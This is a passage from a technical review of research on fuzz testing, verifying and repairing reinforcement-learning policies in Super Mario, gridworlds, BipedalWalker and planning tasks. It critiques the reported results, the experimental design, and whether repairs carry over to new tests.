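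Aichernig and his coauthors located the point from the length of the episodes and added fuzz demonstration steps from around it to the repair experiences. They also raised the weight of the large-margin term back to 1 and the number of pre-training updates to 500,000, because the policy now needed a larger change. After this second round, the policy earned more reward than even the agents trained with DQfD from the beginning, and it still rarely failed tests. The method can therefore rescue a poor policy, although in this case the tests had not found the decisive fault and the researchers adjusted the data and settings by hand.

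On Level 4, the DDQ agent already earned a high reward, so only its safety needed repair. Extended training made it less safe, despite the penalty for losing a life. The first round of repair also made it less safe. It corrected most of the original faults but caused failures in tests that the policy had previously passed, and the reward became unstable. The gradual increase in repair experiences and the weaker imitation term should have prevented these regressions. The second round removed most of the faults, but one test still failed in three of the five runs.

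Tappler and colleagues conclude that they can "reliably improve safety". Safety had improved on both levels after two rounds, but on Level 4 the agent was more dangerous after the first round than before it.

**ThreeRoomsLava** was the only gridworld where the authors tried repair. They ran 5,000 tests on the DDQ policy. According to the text, the proportion of failures fell from 0.16 before repair to an average of 0.0062 afterwards, a statistically significant reduction. The repaired agent stayed away from dangerous squares next to the lava and reached the goal in fewer steps. Extended training did not lower the failure rate.

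The starting value of 0.16 may be a misprint for 0.016. The vertical axis of the accompanying bar chart ends at 0.03, which is too low to show 0.16. The smaller value would also explain why the authors call a standard deviation of 0.013 after extended training "exceptionally high", which would be an odd description if about 16 per cent of the tests failed.

The size of the effect depends on which starting figure is correct. If the failure rate fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, repair removed 96 per cent of the failures, or about 770 in 5,000 tests. If it fell from 0.016, repair removed 61 per cent, or about 50. With 5,000 tests on each side, either reduction would be statistically significant, so the reported significance does not show which figure is right. The raw results were published online and should resolve the discrepancy.

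### Weaknesses in the design

Two of the three policies, for Level 3 and ThreeRoomsLava, came from agents that had never properly learned their task. Repairing these policies meant training them on much of the task, and the training experiments had already shown that fuzz demonstrations help with that. Only the Level 4 experiment tested whether repair could correct a few faults in a competent policy while preserving the rest of its behaviour, and the first round of repair made that policy worse overall.

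Tappler and colleagues left out DistShift1 and LavaCrossingS9N1 because the agents had mastered them within a fair number of episodes. But an agent can master a task and still be unsafe, so these two tasks could have provided further cases of this kind.

Aichernig and his coauthors also repaired only DDQ agents. In their framework, the agent being tested has already trained with DQfD on fuzz demonstrations. They did not show that repair helps such an agent, and it might help less because the repair experiences come from those same demonstrations. Repair could still put more emphasis on the steps near the faults.

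For each Mario level, all five runs started from the same DDQ policy, so their results show only how much the outcome of repair varies for that policy. Another policy might have different faults, which might be easier or harder to correct.

Another problem is that Tappler and colleagues used the same test suite to find the faults and to measure the success of the repair. The algorithm selects its training data around the failed tests, so one would expect it to improve at least on those tests. The fuzz demonstrations also come from the reference demonstration on which every test starts, so the training data and the tests may follow similar routes. The undetected fault on Level 3 shows how much such a suite can miss. Other researchers have since checked repaired agents with different test generators, and Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning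 Agents*, found that the gains often did not carry over to the new tests. Tappler and colleagues could have checked their repaired agents in a similar way with the two larger suites from their 2022 paper, which start the agent slightly off the boundary states.

It is also unclear which part of the repair algorithm improves the policy. Extended training uses no demonstrations, so the comparison shows that demonstrations plus more training are better than more training alone, but not that selecting the steps near a fault matters. To test that, the authors would have had to retrain the same policy on all the fuzz demonstrations, with the same gradual increase in their share and the same number of updates. If this worked equally well, a developer could still use the search for repair states to decide when to retrain, but the search would contribute nothing to the retraining itself. The effect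 of the gradual increase is also unknown, since the authors did not compare it with a constant share of repair experiences.

Aichernig and his coauthors also did not fully test their opening argument for repair, that it saves developers from starting over. The alternative is to discard a bad DDQ agent and train a new one with DQfD, which takes 20,000 episodes including the fuzzing. Two rounds of repair take 15,000 and a single round takes 10,000. On Level 3 the repaired agents also earned more reward than the new ones, but the authors do not report how often the new ones failed the safety tests.

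## Whether testing and repair can make a learned controller dependable

Tappler and colleagues want to "raise the level of dependability" of learned policies. They give their reasons at various points in the papers of 2022 and 2024, and together these form an argument with four premises:

1. A high reward does not establish that a policy is safe.
2. Formal verification does not scale to large neural networks, and methods that enforce safety at run time usually need a faithful model of the environment.
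3. Automated search reaches dangerous situations that ordinary evaluation misses.
4. Developers can correct the failures they find without training a new policy.

If all four are true, a developer who alternates testing and repair should get a safer policy than one who only trains and measures reward. To rely on the policy in situations nobody has tested, the developer would also need tests that represent those situations and repairs that remove more faults than they introduce.

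### Good results without safety

An agent can do well in ordinary evaluation and still fail in many ways. Kang and colleagues tested an agent that controls BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot fell in only 1.6 per cent of randomly generated starting conditions, but in 12 hours MDPFuzz, the most productive of the fuzzers the researchers compared, found almost 12,000 different crashes. Many were probably near-duplicates, since even a slightly different start made a crash count as different. But the researchers counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the same task, so the failures were avoidable.

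One could object that reward is still a fair guide, since its correlation with failure rate was −0.7 in the 2022 experiments, or that tests put the agent in places it would never reach by itself. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, trained two agents with the same reward to cross a small gridworld with lava and slippery squares. One always started from the same square and the other from random squares. The agent with random starts was safe wherever safety was possible, while the other was unsafe in an area near the lava. Someone who always started that agent from its usual square might never notice.

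Tappler and colleagues answered in 2022 that a safe agent should avoid violations in any situation. This is reasonable for a robot that people may push off course, but strict for a game that always begins at the same point. The gridworld also suggests varying the starting states during training as a remedy that takes less work than repair.

### Verification and the need for a model

In 2022 Tappler and colleagues wrote that verification could not yet handle neural networks of industrial size, and that shielding typically needs a complete model of the environment. *Test Where Decisions Matter*, which Tappler and Könighofer later coauthored, weakens the first claim. Its method can prove a policy safe without analysing the policy's network. It only checks which action the policy takes in a given state, so the size of the network hardly matters. However, it requires the environment's complete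 Markov decision process and a policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

For each state, the program calculates two probabilities that the agent will stay safe. The optimistic estimate, e_opt, assumes that the policy picks the safest action wherever the program has not yet queried it. The pessimistic estimate assumes the most dangerous action. If the pessimistic estimate reaches the required level, the policy is safe from that state, whatever it does in the states the program has not queried. If even the optimistic estimate is too low, the policy is unsafe from there. To settle the remaining states, the program ranks them by how much the choice of action matters:

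rank(s) = max [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)]

The maximum runs over all pairs of actions a and a′. If turning away from the lava keeps the best achievable probability of safety at 1 and stepping forward lowers it to 0.7, the rank is 0.3. In the middle of an empty room, every action leaves the probability at 1, so the rank is 0 and the program need not query the policy there. The program queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, fixes the policy's chosen actions in the model and recalculates both estimates.

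Pranger and colleagues classified all 196 states of the lava gridworld with 33 queries. They also checked drone controllers that other researchers had designed to be safe, in a model with 25,517 states. At the two highest noise levels, they found 15 and 775 states in which the controller was unsafe although a safe choice existed. For the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result was no longer a proof, because an untested state in a group may still be unsafe.

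Verification is therefore limited more by the need for a model of the environment than by the network. Where a model is easy to write down, as in a gridworld, the case for relying on tests is weak. The method could probably show whether the repaired ThreeRoomsLava policy still has unsafe states. For Super Mario Bros., which Tappler and colleagues treat as a black box, the case for testing still holds. Pranger and colleagues plan to learn models from data, but a proof based on a learned model would be only as reliable as that model.

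### What a passed test suite establishes

In 2022 every test suite found safety violations in every agent. This shows that search can find failures, but not that it finds them better than a simpler method would. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing. On BipedalWalker, random testing found more distinct crashes in 12 hours than four of the fuzzers, because it could run more tests. In the driving simulator CARLA, where the space of situations is much larger, three of the five fuzzers beat random testing. The ICSE paper does not compare boundary states with random points on the reference demonstration, so it is unclear how much the backtracking search improves the tests.

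A more serious problem arises when the tests find nothing. Suppose a policy passes all 31 tests for Level 3, and each test runs ten times, as in the 2022 experiments. That makes 310 runs without a failure. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/310) ≈ 0.0096

or about 1 per cent. If the average failure rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

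The bound applies to the average over those 31 situations and is much weaker for each one. For a single situation with ten clean runs, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent. A policy could be perfect in 30 situations and die a quarter of the time in the other, and it would still pass the whole suite about once in 18 attempts. To lower the bound to 1 per cent for each situation, the developer would need about 300 clean runs per test, or 9,300 in total.

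The tests are short, so they could be repeated more times. But more repetitions would not extend the bound to situations outside the suite, such as the point on Level 3 where the repaired agent kept dying. Pranger and colleagues concede that methods designed to find failures give no assurance when the tests pass, because they lack a proper measure of coverage. For conventional software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests have executed. The closest equivalent for a network is neuron coverage, the share of its units that the tests activate. Tappler and Lorber, in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, call the adequacy of tests for learned policies an open question and note evidence that raising neuron coverage may not help and may even do harm.

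Tappler has also tried to generalise from an agent's observed decisions to situations it has not met. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, describes LEGIBLE, a method that extracts readable rules from a policy's recorded behaviour. In Pac-Man, one such rule is to avoid moving north when there is a wall to the north. A user who knows the game would expect the same to hold for the other three directions. The program then forces the agent to follow the generalised rules and measures its return. If the return improves, the agent had not learned the general rule, and the rule explains the weakness.

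In Pac-Man, about 15 per cent of the learned rules exposed a weakness, and in a highway driving task, enforcing the best set of rules roughly quadrupled the return. These figures measure performance, not safety. The rules also refer to features such as a ghost's direction, which a policy that takes only pixels as input does not provide. Still, a rule can cover many states, whereas a boundary test covers one state and what follows from it.

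### Repair with a guarantee

The repair experiments on Levels 3 and 4 support the premise that developers can correct failures without starting again, although the first round on Level 4 also introduced new failures. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues object in general to repair by retraining, because penalising a policy's faulty decisions during retraining does not guarantee that those decisions change and does not necessarily keep other changes small. Their own method guarantees that the faulty decisions change and directly minimises the changes to the policy's parameters.

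They define a fault as a decision that may take the agent from a state where it could certainly have stayed safe to one where it no longer can. If a car brakes too late and crashes, the fault may be an earlier decision to accelerate. Fuzzing finds unsafe runs, and a separate analysis finds the faulty decisions in them. By contrast, a failed test in the Graz method shows only that the policy went wrong at some point during the test.

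Each policy is an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree sorts the current state into one of its leaves, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all trees and takes the action with the highest total. To repair the policy, a solver looks for the smallest total change to the leaf scores that changes the policy's action in every faulty state.

Suppose that in one faulty state the first tree gives accelerating 3 points and braking 2, and the second tree gives 2 points to each, so accelerating wins by 5 to 4. Lowering accelerating's score in the first tree's leaf to just under 2 makes braking win. Every other state that reaches that leaf gets the new score, so the repair may also correct similar faults. If two faulty states reach the same leaf in every tree and no change of scores works for both, the program adds another tree.

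Each repair guarantees that the policy will take a different action in the faulty state, but that action may also be faulty. If so, the next round rules it out too. Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a safe policy if the number of states is finite, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited.

The share of unsafe starting states fell in 18 of the 21 tasks in their main results. The program proved the final policy safe in six. In 12 others, verification ran out of time or memory even though the original policies had only 20 small trees, which supports what Tappler and colleagues say about scale. In a car-following task, the repair generalised well beyond the faults used to make it. Changing the leaf scores reduced the measured share of unsafe starting states from 22.4 per cent to zero. When the researchers corrected only the exact faulty states for comparison,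 the share stayed at 22.4 per cent.

A small change in scores can still cause a large change in behaviour. In one version of Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, the repaired policy reached the goal in 37 per cent of runs, down from 92 per cent, because it had started to loop. Cascioli and colleagues' results also show a fall in the success rate from 17.2 to 13.8 per cent in one of the truck-driving tasks, although they describe Blocksworld as the only exception to their finding that policies became safer without reaching the goal less often.

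Tappler and colleagues could reply that their method, although it lacks the guarantee, works on a wider range of policies, including some to which this one does not apply. The tree policies receive a short list of state variables, such as positions and speeds. A Mario agent receives only images, and its network has no leaves that a solver could adjust separately. The fault analysis must also determine whether an agent could still have stayed safe, which is hard without access to the underlying state.

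### Training from the states where tests fail

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, used test results during training instead of repairing a finished policy. They define a "bug" as a state in which the policy does worse than it could, whether or not this is dangerous. They find bugs by comparing a state with an easier version of it. If the policy repeatedly earns less reward in the easier state, it must be making a mistake there.

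The researchers tested the policy after every 2 per cent of training and started some of the following episodes from the bugs they had found. They compared this guided training with ordinary training in six environments, with five runs each. Among policies with similar rewards, those from guided training had clearly fewer bugs in Lunar Lander and Highway and slightly fewer in two gridworlds. The results were mixed in Intersection and a two-legged walking task. Guided training also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often.

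Eniser and colleagues suspect that in hard environments, a policy training on bugs loses the ability to solve the task from its normal starting states, and then swings back and forth between handling those states and handling the bugs. If tests find only a few bugs, the policy may overfit to them. Both problems could affect the Graz method, which concentrates its training data around failed tests. But its demonstrations show the agent how to escape the danger, whereas Eniser and colleagues' agents had to discover this for themselves.

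### Whether repairs carry over to other tests

A repair is of limited use if it only helps the policy pass the tests that prompted it. Kang and colleagues examined this in July 2026 with the BipedalWalker agent. They ran each of their five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the agent on the crashes each method found. The training data combined 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 normal steps, and they sampled each crash step ten times as often as a normal one. They then fuzzed every repaired agent for another 12 hours with the same fuzzer and with each of the others. They also ran each repaired agent from 1,000 random starting conditions, in which the original agent had failed 1.6 per cent of the time.

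| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change in crashes found by the other methods | Failures from random starts | New failures (regressions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −51.2% to +15.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −59.3% to +23.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | −57.7% to +47.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | −2.4% to +27.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
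| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −79.5% to −2.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | −19.5% to +30.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

When the same method tested the repaired agent, it found between 0 and 41.5 per cent fewer crashes. When a different method tested it, crashes increased in 12 of the 30 combinations. Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz led to a repair that helped against every method. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that SeqDivFuzz discards runs that resemble earlier ones, which leaves more varied training data.

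The repair based on QDFuzz shows why the choice of test matters. QDFuzz found 41.5 per cent fewer crashes afterwards, but the agent failed slightly more often from random starts, by about three failures in 1,000, which could be chance. The regressions are more worrying because, if the regression rate refers to the same 1,000 starting conditions, more than two thirds of each repaired agent's failures were new. After the SeqDivFuzz repair, for example, the agent still failed 16 times, and 14 of those failures were in conditions that the original agent had handled correctly, so the repair fixed most of the old faults but introduced about as many new ones.

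This study tests the general idea of retraining on failures, not the Graz method. Kang and colleagues excluded the 2022 search-based testing method from their comparison because, they said, such methods lacked public code or were hard to replicate. They also decided against the ICSE repair procedure, which they considered too complex and too closely tied to particular scenarios to transfer. The code for the ICSE paper is public, but their objection to the repair procedure is fair, since the Mario repair depends on a game whose state the program can restore and on a distance measure chosen for that game.

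The training data also differ. A crash shows the agent which actions ended badly, but not what it should have done. A fuzz demonstration shows a sequence of actions that worked, so repairs based on demonstrations might carry over better. However, these repairs might overfit in the same way, because all the demonstrations for a level derive from one reference demonstration.

Robotics researchers have also recently tried to limit regressions through their choice of training data. In *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent studies a robot policy's failures and writes programs that recover from them in simulation. The researchers then fine-tune the policy on equal shares of successful recoveries and its original demonstrations, to keep it from forgetting what it could already do. They report that its success rate without help rose over successive rounds on three sets of tasks.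 The Graz repair also ends with an even mix, but half of it comes from the policy's current behaviour instead of its original training data, so examples of what the policy used to do correctly can disappear.
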